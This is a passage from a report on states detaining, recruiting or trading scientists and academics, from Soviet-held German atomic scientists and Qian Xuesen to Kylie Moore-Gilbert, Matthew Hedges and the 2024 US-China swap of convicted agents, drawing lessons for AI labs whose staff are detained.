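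By the time the last atomic scientists from Sukhumi returned to East Germany in April 1955, Western officers knew who had worked with whom. Hertz and Steenbeck refused to defect, but many of their assistants did. Riehl defected as soon as he learned he could not keep his Stalin Prize money. Lowenhaupt wrote that the questioning produced technical detail "in a richness unbelievable to one who has never witnessed this procedure".

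Even dull details were useful. The CIA knew that the Soviets were buying several million square feet of fine nickel mesh a year. Some of the Germans had helped set up the factory that turned the mesh into barriers for gaseous diffusion, and they knew how much mesh the workers wasted in cutting. The CIA could use that figure to estimate how much barrier the Soviets were making.

The interrogators also noticed that the Germans' equations for gaseous diffusion looked familiar. Someone checked the wartime papers of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Allied bomb project who had spied for the Soviet Union, and found the same symbols and formulas. The Soviets had given stolen Western research to their German specialists, who then brought it back to the West.

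The questioning yielded limited information, partly because the Soviets told the Germans only what they needed for their own work. Several prisoners of war had heard of the main enrichment plant but knew it only as "Kefirstadt", after a local milk drink. The information was also old. The scientists came home in 1955, six years after the first Soviet nuclear test had surprised Washington. The Soviets opened an industrial centrifuge plant in the Urals long after they had taken the Germans off the project, but a few years later, in about 1967, Lowenhaupt still believed that they had never put the centrifuge to use.

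### Listening, questioning and forced work

A hidden microphone can record things prisoners would never tell a captor, including gaps in their own knowledge. An interrogator probably could not have got Heisenberg to admit that he had never calculated the critical mass. But a listener has to wait for the right subject to come up. Rittner avoided the wait by telling his prisoners about Hiroshima and leaving them to discuss it.

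An interrogator can ask directly for the missing detail, but the prisoner learns something about the interrogator from each question. Questioning also works best with people who want to help. The 1955 interrogations went so well partly because the scientists had chosen to defect and no longer had much reason to protect the Soviet Union. A prisoner in Chen's position has far less reason to help.

Putting scientists to work is slow and expensive, because the captor must provide laboratories and local engineers and wait years for results. But it was the only one of the three methods that produced a new machine. In 1946 Zippe did not yet know how to build a working centrifuge, so he could not have told the Soviets how to do it.

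Some knowledge takes only a sentence to pass on. If a colleague had convinced Heisenberg in 1941 that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235, not tons, he could have worked out most of the theory in a week, though Germany would still have had to produce the uranium. An AI researcher might give away something similar by confirming that a training method works on a very large model, or that a rival's favourite idea has failed. An interrogator could get that information in an afternoon, and it would save the other side an expensive experiment.

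Other knowledge takes years of shared work to develop, but people may eventually be able to write it down. How to build a centrifuge proved easier to write down than how to build the lasers Harry Collins studied. Once Zippe had chosen the right parts and described them, small teams elsewhere could build on his work, including an Australian group that had three to six researchers in its first three years. A captor who held an AI engineer for long enough, with colleagues and a large computing cluster, might end up with a model and written instructions for building one.

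A state that makes a foreign scientist useful in this way also teaches them its secrets, so it has to keep the scientist in the country or accept that they may take those secrets home. The United States faced the same choice over the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen before it let him leave for China in 1955. The Soviets' cooling-off period failed with Zippe because centrifuge design was moving slowly and his knowledge was still ahead of the West's when he left. Such a period would work better in AI, where most of what an engineer knows about a particular model is obsolete within three years.

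## Kylie Moore-Gilbert and attempts to recruit detained academics

The Soviet Union held captured German scientists for years because it wanted their work. A state can also offer a detained researcher early release in exchange for spying for it at home. Kylie Moore-Gilbert, an Australian academic imprisoned in Iran from 2018 to 2020, says the Revolutionary Guards made her this offer many times. She refused in writing while still in prison, and a copy of her refusal reached people outside, so a written record from the time supports her account.

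### A flight home from Tehran

Moore-Gilbert, who is also a British citizen, lectured in Islamic studies at the University of Melbourne. In August 2018 she flew to Iran for a university programme on Islam and did some research interviews there. Three weeks later, after she had checked in for her flight home, the intelligence branch of the Revolutionary Guards arrested her. The Guards are a military force separate from Iran's regular army, and they run their own ward, 2-A, inside Tehran's Evin prison. They drove her to a secret location and served her a large piece of chocolate cake as the questioning began, according to a review of her memoir in Australian Book Review.

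She later wrote to Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister, that another academic on the programme and one of her interviewees had reported her to the Guards as suspicious. The full text is in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Moore-Gilbert’s Letter to Australian PM*. A Revolutionary Court began trying her for espionage around the start of June 2019, and on 31 July it sentenced her to ten years in prison.

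### Isolation, threats and an offer

The Guards first held her in solitary confinement for seven months, which she said drove her to consider suicide, according to the BBC's *Kylie Moore-Gilbert*. Her cell measured two metres by three. Later she had cellmates, but over nine months in 2019 she was allowed only one phone call, a three-minute conversation with her father. The judge had allowed her phone calls and English books, but the Guards, who wanted to recruit her, blocked the calls, and the officer in charge of her case withheld the books.

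They also used violence and threats. Guards beat her after she tried to smuggle out a letter, and she was forcibly injected with a tranquilliser, according to The New Daily's *Kylie Moore-Gilbert details how she was tortured in an Iranian prison* (2021). She told Morrison that the Guards had tried to use her to lure her husband, an Israeli citizen, to Iran so they could imprison him too.

Moore-Gilbert refused the offer in a letter dated 23 August 2019, one of ten prison letters in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Moore-Gilbert’s Letters from Revolutionary Guard’s Prison Ward Reveal Struggle to “Survive”* (2020). She told her case manager to treat it as an "official and definitive rejection of your offer". She wrote that neither her sentence nor the result of her appeal would change her mind, and that she wanted to live freely when she left Iran, "not under the shadow of extortion and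 threats". The timing suited the Guards because she had just received a ten-year sentence and was waiting for her appeal, which made a promise of freedom more valuable to her than it would have been a few months earlier.

In November the Guards showed her two contradictory rulings on that appeal. One upheld her ten-year sentence and the other cut it to 13 months, which she had already served. Her case manager said the 13-month ruling was a fake, an illegal attempt by her lawyer and her ambassador to free her, but a security officer told her it had come through official channels. She thought the Guards were playing "an awful game" with her hopes. The conflicting rulings may also have reflected a real dispute between the court and the Guards. She did not link the rulings to the offer in her letters.

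Moore-Gilbert's written refusal is strong evidence that the Guards did make her an offer. She addressed it to the man who had made the offer and sent a copy to a prosecutor, with whom she had already discussed the subject in front of the Guards' head of legal affairs. Both recipients would have known if she had invented the offer. The exact wording is less certain, because the centre published a translation of what she called her "terrible Farsi", from a text passed on by an anonymous source. After her release she repeated the claim in a television interview.

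It is less clear what the Guards wanted from her. The New Arab's *Iran detainee Kylie Moore-Gilbert says IRGC wanted to be taught Hebrew* quotes a scene from the memoir in which an interrogator tells her to make an offer of her own, then suggests that she teach the Guards Hebrew. Recruiters often begin with a small, harmless favour because it makes a second one easier to ask for, but this was an odd request to make of someone the Guards had accused of spying for Israel.

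### Iran's version

Iran maintains that Moore-Gilbert was a spy. Its foreign ministry said she had violated national security and would serve her sentence with the same legal rights as any other prisoner. When she left, state media described her as an agent of Israel. An officer could have found her Hebrew and her husband's nationality suspicious, but Iran has not published any evidence that she spied. Moore-Gilbert says part of the accusation came from a mistake by the Guards, who claimed she had spied in Iran before she first arrived there (Arab News' *Ex-Tehran hostage* (2022)).

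Iran released Moore-Gilbert in November 2020, after 804 days, as three Iranians flew home from Thailand. In 2012, Thai police had arrested two of them and Malaysia had arrested the third over a plot to bomb Israeli diplomats in Bangkok. The plot was discovered when explosives went off in the house they were renting. Iranian state media said all three had been held on false charges. Australia would not confirm a swap.

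### Djalali's ten years

Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian specialist in disaster medicine, says that Iranian intelligence officers tried to recruit him before his arrest. In a 2017 letter from Evin prison, he wrote that they had asked him in 2014 to collect information in Europe, including on critical infrastructure and counter-terrorism plans, and that he had told them he was a scientist, not a spy. Iran arrested him during a work visit in April 2016, and a court sentenced him to death the following year.

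Iranian prosecutors accused Djalali of giving Israel details of nuclear and military scientists, two of whom were later assassinated. State television broadcast a confession that he says interrogators forced him to make. His story is plausible, because someone who plans for disasters may know how a country would cope with an attack. But it has less support than Moore-Gilbert's, because he first told it publicly when he already faced a possible death sentence, and no known document from 2014 backs it up.

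Sweden brought two citizens home in a prisoner swap with Iran in June 2024, but not Djalali. VUB, the Brussels university where he was a guest lecturer, quotes his message to the Swedish prime minister: "you decided to leave me behind". In March 2025 Sweden summoned the Iranian ambassador over Djalali's failing health and again demanded consular access, according to a Swedish foreign ministry press release.

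A year later Iran executed another Swedish citizen it had arrested in June 2025. Sweden's foreign minister condemned the proceedings against him in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Maria Malmer Stenergard on the execution* (2026). The man appears to be Kourosh Keyvani, whom Iran hanged for spying for Israel, according to Iran Human Rights' *Dual National Kourosh Keyvani Third Man Hanged for Israel Espionage in 2026* (2026). In August 2026, Amnesty International Österreich warned in *Iran*, a petition for Djalali's release, that he too was in extreme danger because Iran had hanged several people as spies after its conflict with Israel and the United States.

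### A student told to rob the Foreign Office

Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, spent two weeks in the United Arab Emirates in 2018 researching its security structure. Officers seized him at Dubai airport in May as he was leaving. He says they questioned him for up to 15 hours a day and sometimes made him stand in ankle cuffs. They offered him a lenient sentence if he stole documents from the British Foreign Office, according to City AM's *UAE asked Matthew Hedges to spy on the UK, freed academic says*. He had a panic attack, wondering how he could get them. Under threat of torture at a military base, he signed a confession that he says was false (The New Arab's *UAE pressured detained British student Matthew Hedges 'to spy on UK'* (2018)).

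On 21 November a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced Matthew Hedges to life in prison for spying for a foreign state. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE statement regarding the status of convicted spy and British national* (2018), he had endangered the country's military, economic and political security, and his family had asked the president for clemency. The president pardoned him five days after the verdict. Middle East Eye's *With Matthew Hedges, the UAE is up to its old bullying games* notes that Emirati officials still called him a "100 per cent secret service operative" and showed a video, inaudible in places, of him confessing.

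Alex Younger, then head of the British intelligence service MI6, said he could not understand how the Emiratis had concluded that Hedges was an MI6 officer. A spy chief would probably deny it even if it were true, but British officials usually refuse to discuss who works for MI6, so the denial is some evidence that Hedges did not. Asking him for secret documents made sense if the interrogators believed he was an officer, but if he was only a student, he could not have supplied them.

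### Recruit or trade?

A captor can trade a prisoner only once, and only if another government holds somebody it wants. A researcher it recruits might report for years, and the captor would not need any concession from the researcher's home government. The researcher would also go back to work and keep learning, which matters in AI because an engineer's knowledge goes out of date quickly.

Moore-Gilbert believes that the Guards first tried to recruit her and that this lengthened her imprisonment. She told Sky News Australia that they avoided "any meaningful negotiations" with Australia because they wanted to recruit her.

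Publicity probably makes detainees harder to recruit. The press first reported Moore-Gilbert's detention in September 2019, a few weeks after her written refusal. Until then, she could have gone home and returned to her job with few people knowing where she had been. The Parliament of Australia's *Supporting detainees and their families*, part of a Senate inquiry report, records former detainees' complaints that Australian diplomats routinely advise families to stay quiet. The diplomats replied that confidentiality is often in the prisoner's interest but that families are free to decide. Sean Turnell, an Australian economist whom Myanmar imprisoned, told the inquiry that media attention had protected him from abuse.

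### Agents who can go home

Some coerced agents have been very useful. During the Second World War the British security service MI5 caught German spies in Britain, gave some of them a choice between cooperating and probable execution, and had them send false reports to Germany for years. But MI5 kept these agents within reach and controlled what they sent.

A researcher who flies home can stop answering messages or tell their own country's security service everything. That service may then ask them to stay in touch and pass on false information, which the captor will have trouble telling from the truth. A person who agreed out of fear has no reason to take risks or work hard. The captor may also have chosen badly, since somebody who will sign anything to get out of a cell will exaggerate what information they can obtain.

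A captor keeps its hold over a researcher for longer if the researcher has relatives in the country, as many engineers at American AI labs do. The captor can also use a signed agreement or a recorded confession as blackmail. This doesn't make the researcher a more capable agent, but it could frighten them into copying a file.

### Only the refusals become public

Moore-Gilbert, Djalali and Hedges all say they resisted or could not do what their captors wanted. The Center for Human Rights in Iran reports that other foreigners held in ward 2-A have described the same pressure to spy. These accounts show that states try to recruit detainees, but they provide little evidence of how often states succeed. Anyone who accepts has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the public hears mostly from people who refused.

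George Blake, an MI6 officer, is a rare known case of a prisoner who spied for a foreign service after returning home. North Korean forces captured him in Seoul in 1950, and he began working for Soviet intelligence in captivity. MI6 took him back in 1953, and he betrayed its operations until a defector's information exposed him in 1961. Blake always said that he had volunteered out of conviction, so his case is poor evidence that pressuring prisoners works. It does suggest that a successful recruitment can stay hidden for years, even inside an intelligence service.

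### When a detained employee comes back

An AI lab whose employee returns from detention therefore can't estimate from past cases how likely it is that the person agreed to spy. Assuming that they did would be unfair and bad for security, because blackmail works only if the victim fears exposure. An employee who expects to be fired for signing something in a cell will hide it, and the captor can then threaten to reveal it. The lab can remove most of that threat by promising in advance that nobody will lose their job for what they said or signed under duress, provided they report it.

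The lab should not rely on the government to look after returnees. The Parliament of Australia heard that Moore-Gilbert got no counselling or debriefing, and saw a doctor only after two weeks, at her own insistence. Some other returnees approached intelligence agencies themselves and were turned away. About a week after returning home, Hedges said that British authorities had not yet debriefed him, according to Middle East Eye's *British student reveals details of mistreatment by UAE captors*. The Australian Government (2026) has since promised to improve debriefing and reintegration, and to bring its agencies together to discuss detention as a means of foreign interference.

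Medical and psychological care should come first, from people who do not report to the lab's security team. The debriefing can wait until the employee is fit for it, unless someone else is under urgent threat. The lab should say beforehand who will see the notes and what it may have to tell the authorities, and let the employee bring a lawyer. It should replace any devices and passwords the captor could have obtained. It may also need to suspend the employee's access to the most sensitive systems for a while, which is easier to accept if the same rule and time limit apply to everyone who has been detained.

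Background checks also need care. Hedges still had an espionage conviction years after his pardon. Kay Danes, an Australian whom Laos imprisoned for 322 days and later pardoned, describes how such convictions resurface in employment screening without explanation. In *A Pardon Is Not Proof of Justice* (2026), she calls for governments to issue letters stating that a case was not an ordinary criminal matter. A lab can ask for such a letter but should not treat its absence as suspicious, because Australia provides them only case by case.

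The most useful questions in the debriefing are about the captor. The lab needs to know what the interrogators asked, what they already knew and which colleagues they named, because those colleagues may be planning trips too.

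## Scientists released in exchanges, from Qian Xuesen to Laurent Vinatier

Australia would not call Kylie Moore-Gilbert's release a swap. Governments often avoid the word, so it can be hard to tell what they gave up to get a particular person back. Historians still disagree on this point about Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States kept from leaving for five years. It let him go to China in 1955, just as China was freeing American prisoners. He later led China's missile programme, so his case is also the best test of whether holding a scientist for years makes their knowledge less dangerous.

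### Two conflicting orders

Qian, whose name American documents spell Tsien Hsue-shen, came from China in 1935 to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) under Theodore von Kármán, a leading expert on aerodynamics, and helped him establish the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which worked on the first American missiles. By 1945 he had top-secret clearance, although he was still a Chinese citizen. That year he went to Germany to study Nazi rocket research and questioned Wernher von Braun, the designer of the V-2 missile. Von Kármán recalled in *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, a chapter of his memoirs, that he had to interrogate his own former teacher and that Qian was with him when he did.

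In 1949 Qian applied for American citizenship. The following June the FBI accused him of attending Communist Party meetings, and the government revoked his clearance. He denied ever joining the party and, feeling humiliated, decided to go back to China, according to Zuoyue Wang's (2000) review of *Thread of the Silkworm*, Iris Chang's biography of him.

In August 1950 officials seized Qian's luggage and announced that it contained secret code books. These turned out to be tables of logarithms, and investigators later found nothing classified in the shipment. Immigration officers arrested Qian on 7 September and held him for about two weeks, until he posted $15,000 bail. He could then go back to teaching at Caltech but could not leave Los Angeles County. FBI agents followed him and read his mail.

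U.S. immigration officials wanted to deport Qian Xuesen as a Communist, but the military and the State Department considered him too valuable to hand to China, so the government ordered his deportation while also barring him from leaving the country.

### Over a hundred others

Qian was the most famous of a large group of Chinese scientists and students whom the United States stopped from leaving. The Justice Department began blocking departures in late 1950 as a temporary measure. From 1952 a Pentagon research board decided whose training made them too dangerous to let go. In May 1954 Everett Drumright, a State Department official responsible for Asia, counted 120 who were still in the country. Other estimates of the total range up to about 175.

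In *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*, Drumright told a superior that "very few if any" of the Chinese being kept from leaving were good enough to endanger American security by working in China. China was holding Americans in prison at the time, and every complaint about these prisoners let Beijing point out that Washington was also detaining people without a clear legal basis.

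The Justice and Defense departments refused to review the cases unless the State Department promised to release the Chinese students only in direct exchange for Americans. Drumright, of the State Department, objected that such a trade was "dubious morally and legally" and would limit the diplomats' options. But that same month, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked that the British diplomat carrying messages to the Chinese government make "as much of a bargaining point as possible" out of letting the students go.

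### Was he traded for the airmen?

Zuoyue Wang writes that the United States and China exchanged Qian and some Chinese students for American prisoners of war. Other writers describe a secret swap of Qian for captured pilots. The diplomatic cables suggest a looser arrangement.

Hoover wrote in *Telegram 678 to Geneva* that by 24 March 1955 the United States had lifted its orders against everyone except Qian. On 31 July China released 11 American airmen whom it had convicted of espionage. Its ambassador, Wang Bingnan, announced the release the next day as he opened talks in Geneva with the American diplomat Alexis Johnson. The United States lifted the order against Qian on 3 August.

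Beijing seems not to have known this. On 7 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) criticized Wang Bingnan for not challenging the American claim that all restrictions had ended, and told him to cite a letter Qian had written in June asking for help. Wang did so the next day. Johnson reported in *Telegram 354 from Geneva* that he had answered "if he wants to go he can". On 10 September the two governments agreed on the return of civilians, and Qian sailed a week later.

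So the letter came up in Geneva only after Qian was free to leave, though many accounts credit it with winning his freedom there. A connection with the airmen is harder to rule out, because the American decision came three days after their release. But China had already released them by then, and none of these cables records a promise to release Qian in return.

Neither side wanted its concessions to look like a trade. *Negotiating the Return of Civilians* (Xia, 2021) shows from Chinese archives that Chinese diplomats tried hard to avoid exchanging convicted Americans for students. An exchange would have equated people Beijing called criminals with people it considered innocent. Yet in May 1954 a Chinese spokesman reportedly told a journalist that the imprisoned Americans were hostages for fifty students, according to a note to one of Dulles's telegrams. A month later, in *The Secretary of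 State to the United States Delegation at the Geneva* conference, the State Department proposed releasing students in batches of ten or fifteen, with "no implication of exchange of hostages".

Each government probably made concessions hoping the other would follow. If Washington thought it was trading Qian for its prisoners, the trade was a poor one. *Telegram 1294 from Geneva* (Johnson, 1955) reports that in December China said it had released 26 of 40 American "law breakers" since August. Two CIA officers captured in 1952 stayed in prison until the 1970s.

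China wanted Qian back, but its bigger aim was for India to look after Chinese citizens in the United States. The Foreign Ministry called this the "core issue". Chinese officials believed that if Washington agreed and supplied a list of those citizens, it would in effect be recognizing the Communist government. They could use Qian's letter as proof that Chinese citizens needed a protector.

### What China's missiles owed to him

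Within months of his return, Qian was urging China's leaders to build missiles. He became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the country's missile institute, which started with fewer than 200 staff, according to the space history site Bricks in Space. China had hardly any rocket industry, so it needed someone to decide what to attempt first, find people and teach them, and few people anywhere had done as much of that as Qian.

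The Soviet Union provided help that Qian could not. In December 1957 it secretly shipped two R-2 missiles to China, and it sent engineers to explain how to make them. The R-2 was an improved V-2, the weapon Qian had studied in Germany. China launched its own copy in November 1960, a few months after the Soviet advisers left. The first missile that Chinese engineers designed themselves crashed in March 1962, and they needed two more years to get an improved version to fly. In 1966 a later model carried a nuclear warhead to a test site.

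*China's Space Development History* calls Qian the father of the missile and satellite programmes, but it also credits Soviet assistance and Chinese self-reliance. Several of the chief designers, including Tu Shou'e and Liang Shoupan, had also studied at MIT and returned to China before anyone tried to stop such scientists from leaving. Even the Silkworm anti-ship missile, named in the title of Chang's biography of Qian, came from a Soviet design.

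Historians cannot settle how much difference Qian made because much of the evidence is in closed Chinese archives, as Zuoyue Wang noted. In *A dragon in winter*, Day blames most writers on Qian for the confusion. American intelligence added to it. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a congressional committee that Qian had worked on the Titan missile and taken its technology to China. In *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*, Aftergood (2008) points out that the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, after Qian had left.

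China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian, because it had Soviet missiles to copy and other trained engineers. It would probably have begun later and had more false starts. A plausible guess is that his absence would have delayed the work by a few years.

### Does knowledge go stale in detention?

Many later accounts explain the five-year delay as an attempt to let Qian's technical knowledge go out of date. The Soviets did the same with the centrifuge engineer Gernot Zippe before they released him. American documents from the time give a slightly different reason. Officials asked whether a person's training, which stays useful much longer than a secret, would be dangerous in Chinese hands.

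Delaying Qian's departure until 1955 protected American secrets fairly well. He lost access to new ones in June 1950, and what he already knew grew more dated. By 1955 the United States was designing intercontinental missiles, while Qian's inside knowledge came from a time when American engineers were still learning from the V-2. If he had sailed in 1950 as he planned, he would have brought fresh knowledge of American rocketry to a country about to fight American troops in Korea.

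His skills aged much more slowly, and some improved. He could not work on classified projects, so he turned to the general theory of how to control complicated machines, and in 1954 he published a textbook on it, *Engineering Cybernetics*. The theory applies to missile guidance, among other things, so the government had in effect given him several years to study before he became a missile director. He also kept his reputation, which helped him recruit engineers and get a hearing from ministers who could not have judged his equations.

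The delay may not have set China back five years either. In 1950 it had little industry and was soon fighting in Korea, and Soviet help with missiles was still years away. Qian could have begun training students earlier, but he would have had little to build missiles with.

The detention also hurt the United States. A year before officials revoked his clearance, Qian was trying to become an American citizen. Dan Kimball, who was under secretary of the navy in 1950 and had opposed letting him leave, later said "we forced him to go". If officials had left Qian alone, he would probably have stayed, and they would not have needed to detain him until his knowledge was obsolete.

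Most of the other people the United States held had little intention of taking anything to China. In March 1955 Chinese diplomats said 316 students had asked to leave the United States, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955-1957. China. Volume II* (1986). But the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, an American group that followed foreign students, counted only 39 departures among the roughly 150 people the government had detained for their technical skills. Some may have been too afraid to ask to leave, as Wang Bingnan argued, and others had spent years building lives in America.

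An AI engineer's knowledge of a particular model also goes out of date quickly, and some employers already use this delay lawfully by paying departing staff to stay at home for several months before joining a competitor. But a person who has built a research group, and can tell which of ten proposals deserves the computing budget, would still be valuable after five years. They could also keep up with much of the field from home, because many papers and models are public. An exit ban would therefore reduce the value of such people less than that of other staff, although they are the people a government would most want to keep.

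### A historian for a stem-cell researcher

The December 2019 exchange was an explicit trade of one scholar for another. Xiyue Wang, a Chinese-born American, was a doctoral student in history at Princeton University. Iran arrested him in August 2016 while he was researching the Qajar dynasty, which ruled until 1925, in Tehran's archives. A court later sentenced him to ten years in prison for espionage.

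Iranian authorities said he had paid thousands of dollars for access to confidential parts of libraries and digitally copied 4,500 pages, according to EA WorldView (2019). Except for the claim of confidentiality, this could describe ordinary historical research. American officials denied that he was a spy.

Masoud Soleimani, an Iranian stem-cell researcher, was arrested at the airport when he arrived in the United States in 2018. Prosecutors accused him of violating American sanctions by trying to have growth factors, proteins that make cells multiply, brought to Iran without a licence. Iran called the charge bogus. A news report reposted by the Middle East Forum as *In Prisoner Swap, Iran Frees American Held Since 2016* says he was convicted, but this seems to be a mistake. PBS NewsHour's *Iran frees Chinese-American scholar for US-held scientist* (2019) describes him as facing a trial,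 and The Iran Primer refers only to an alleged violation.

The two countries had no embassies in each other's capitals, so Switzerland, which has represented American interests in Tehran since 1980, acted as their intermediary. A senior American official said the deal took three or four weeks of intensive negotiation, according to the Middle East Forum's *United States and Iran Swap Prisoners in Rare Act of Cooperation* (2019). On 7 December a Swiss government plane flew Xiyue Wang from Tehran to Zurich. Brian Hook, the American envoy for Iran, brought Soleimani to Switzerland and went home with Wang, TRT World (2019) reported.

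Iran's state news agency attributed Wang's release to "Islamic clemency", while President Trump thanked Tehran for "a very fair negotiation". Iran's foreign minister then offered a comprehensive exchange of prisoners, according to Crisis Group. Less than four weeks later, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, who was not related to the scientist, and ended any goodwill. The Swiss channel remained in use, and *Switzerland's good offices* (2020), published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, describes another exchange in Zurich the following June.

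### A political scientist for a basketball player

Laurent Vinatier, a French specialist in Russia and its neighbours, worked for the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation that mediates armed conflicts. Russian officers arrested him at a Moscow restaurant in June 2024. They accused him of collecting information about Russia's military without registering as a "foreign agent", and in October a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

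In June 2025 French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a 26-year-old Russian who played for a Moscow basketball club, at the request of the United States as he arrived in Paris with his fiancée. US prosecutors linked him to a network that used ransomware to lock victims' computers and demand payment. They said the network had attacked about 900 companies and two federal agencies. Kasatkin denied the accusations. A French court ruled in favour of extradition in October, according to Nasha Niva's *Russian basketball player detained in France exchanged for Frenchman convicted in Russia* (2026).

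Caucasian Knot (2026) reported that news of a second case against Vinatier, this time for espionage, came out in August 2025, two months after Kasatkin's arrest. Investigators may have found evidence of spying, but the charge was also convenient for Moscow. Vinatier had already served more than a third of his sentence, and espionage carries up to 20 years in Russia, so the new case made him more valuable in a trade and kept him available for longer.

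The exchange took place on 8 January 2026. Vladimir Putin pardoned Vinatier, and the plane that brought Kasatkin to Russia took Vinatier back to France, according to The Record's *Basketball player arrested for alleged ransomware ties freed in Russia-France prisoner swap*. France and Russia had recently signalled that they were ready to talk again, nearly four years after the invasion of Ukraine (The Moscow Times' *French Researcher Back in France After Prisoner Swap With Russia* (2026)). American prosecutors had wanted to try Kasatkin, but the United States received nobody in the exchange.

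### What each side gained

Xiyue Wang, exchanged in 2019, and Vinatier, exchanged in 2026, mattered for their political value. They had done nothing for Iran or Russia, which valued them only because their own governments wanted them home. Each country used its prisoner to get back a citizen facing trial in the United States. By contrast, when the United States and China traded convicted agents in 2024, China recovered people who had worked for it. Qian also had political value, since he gave Beijing a sympathetic example for its campaign over Chinese citizens abroad, but many other detained students could have done the same.

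Qian stood out for his technical value. China gained someone who could run a missile programme, and the United States gave him up after years of treating him mainly as a security problem. Soleimani was also an expert, a doctor with patients and a laboratory, but he had been working in Iran before his arrest, so his return restored what Iran already had. The American case against him concerned proteins he wanted to import, not his knowledge. Kasatkin's technical value depends on whether he was guilty. If he was, his return kept American investigators from questioning a witness who could have told them how the network operated and who protected it, which might have mattered more to Moscow than his computer skills.

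The exchanges also differed in what the captors could have learned from their prisoners before releasing them. Iran had more than three years to question Xiyue Wang, and Russia had 19 months to question Vinatier. Wang studied a dynasty that had fallen almost a century earlier, so he probably had few secrets to reveal. Vinatier, like Min Zin, was more likely to have contacts who interested investigators, such as Russians willing to talk privately to a foreign mediator. If investigators already had those contacts' names, his release could not protect them.

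Qian knew American secrets, so the United States learned nothing by holding him and risked exposing those secrets when he left. A country that bars a foreign-born AI engineer from going home would be in the same position. If a foreign state instead detained the engineer and offered a trade a year later, the home government would get its citizen back, but the engineer's lab would have to assume that the foreign state already had its secrets.

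## The 2024 exchange of convicted Chinese agents

In November 2024 the United States released Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, and Ji Chaoqun, a student who had worked for him, in exchange for three Americans imprisoned in China. Xu had spent years trying to get engineers to share what they knew. Critics say such deals encourage states to arrest more foreigners. The best evidence on this comes from kidnappings by terrorists, and it is mixed.

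### An invitation to lecture

Xu joined China's Ministry of State Security in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu province branch, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. From at least December 2013, he targeted leading aviation companies in the United States and elsewhere.

He often began with a request that sounded harmless. Using a false name, a front company or a university, he arranged for engineers to give talks in China, with their travel paid and a stipend. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how ministry officers took these guests to dinner while others hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms.

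Xu also recruited staff at a French engine maker's plant in China. In 2013 he told one of them to put malware on the work computer of a French colleague who often visited. Xu hoped to use that computer to get into the company's network in France.

In the American case, Xu wanted GE Aviation's fan module, the large fan at the front of a jet engine and the parts around it. GE makes it from composite materials, and no other company had managed to copy it. In March 2017 a GE employee in Cincinnati received an invitation to speak at a Chinese university. He went two months later, met Xu, and accepted a stipend and payment of his expenses.

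After the trip, the FBI took over the employee's side of the correspondence. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. With GE's help, the FBI sent him a two-page company document labeled as proprietary, which made it hard for him to claim later that he thought it was public. In February Xu asked for a copy of the file directory on the employee's work computer, which would have let him choose which files to ask for next.

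Xu also suggested meeting in Europe during one of the employee's business trips. That suited the FBI because China and the United States have no extradition treaty. Xu travelled to Belgium on 1 April 2018 with cash and photographs of the employee, and the Belgian police arrested him. Belgium handed him over that October, and he became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial.

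In November 2021 a jury found Xu guilty of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. Prosecutors charged attempts because the FBI had stepped in before he got the fan technology. They could easily connect the crime to a foreign government because Xu worked for one. The espionage case against Linwei Ding failed on that point. A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in November 2022. China called the allegations "pure fabrications", according to Radio Free Asia's *US sentences Army Reservist to 8 years in prison for spying*.

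### Background reports on engineers

Ji came to Chicago on a student visa in 2013. The following January Xu registered him as an overseas agent of the ministry, and later gave him the names of at least nine people in America to research as possible recruits. When a judge sentenced Ji, the U.S. Department of Justice said that these people included Chinese-born engineers and scientists, some of whom worked for defence contractors, and that the Jiangsu branch hoped to get access to advanced aerospace and satellite technology through them.

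Ji sent Xu reports on eight naturalised American citizens born in China or Taiwan. According to the FBI's 2018 complaint, Ji bought the reports from online background-check companies and attached them to an email as "midterm test questions". Anyone could have ordered the same reports, but they were useful to a recruiter because an address and a list of relatives help in deciding whom to invite to lecture and what to offer.

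In May 2016 Ji joined the US Army through a programme for legal immigrants with scarce skills, such as fluent Chinese. He planned to become a citizen quickly and then get a top-secret clearance. He told an undercover FBI agent that his military identity card got him onto every base and, unprompted, offered to photograph aircraft carriers. VOA reported that the FBI arrested him in September 2018, five months after Xu's arrest. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in January 2023 a judge sentenced him to eight years.

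Ji never got his security clearance, and nobody has shown that anyone on his list agreed to work for China. But he was only about 31 when he was sentenced, and the intelligence service that placed him in the army as a student could have waited ten years for him to become useful.

### Who went home

President Joe Biden granted clemency on 22 November 2024 to Xu, Ji and a third Chinese citizen, Shanlin Jin. Jin's case concerned child pornography, although the headline *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies* (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024) describes all three men as spies. In return China released Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung, who were back in the United States before Thanksgiving.

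Swidan had been in custody since 2012 and under a death sentence for drug offences since 2019. Li had been in custody since 2016 and Leung since 2021, both on espionage charges, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law*. The US government considered all three wrongfully detained.

The two governments described the exchange differently. The US National Security Council announced that the three Americans would soon see their families "for the first time in many years" and did not mention anyone being returned to China. Bloomberg (2024) learned of the swap from an anonymous source. The BBC's *US and China swap three prisoners each in exchange* counted three on each side, but the Associated Press (2024) reported that China said four people had come back. China said the United States had held three of them for "political purposes" and that the fourth was a fugitive wanted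 in China. It named none of them. If the three were Xu, Ji and Jin, China was describing a child pornography case as political, along with two espionage convictions.

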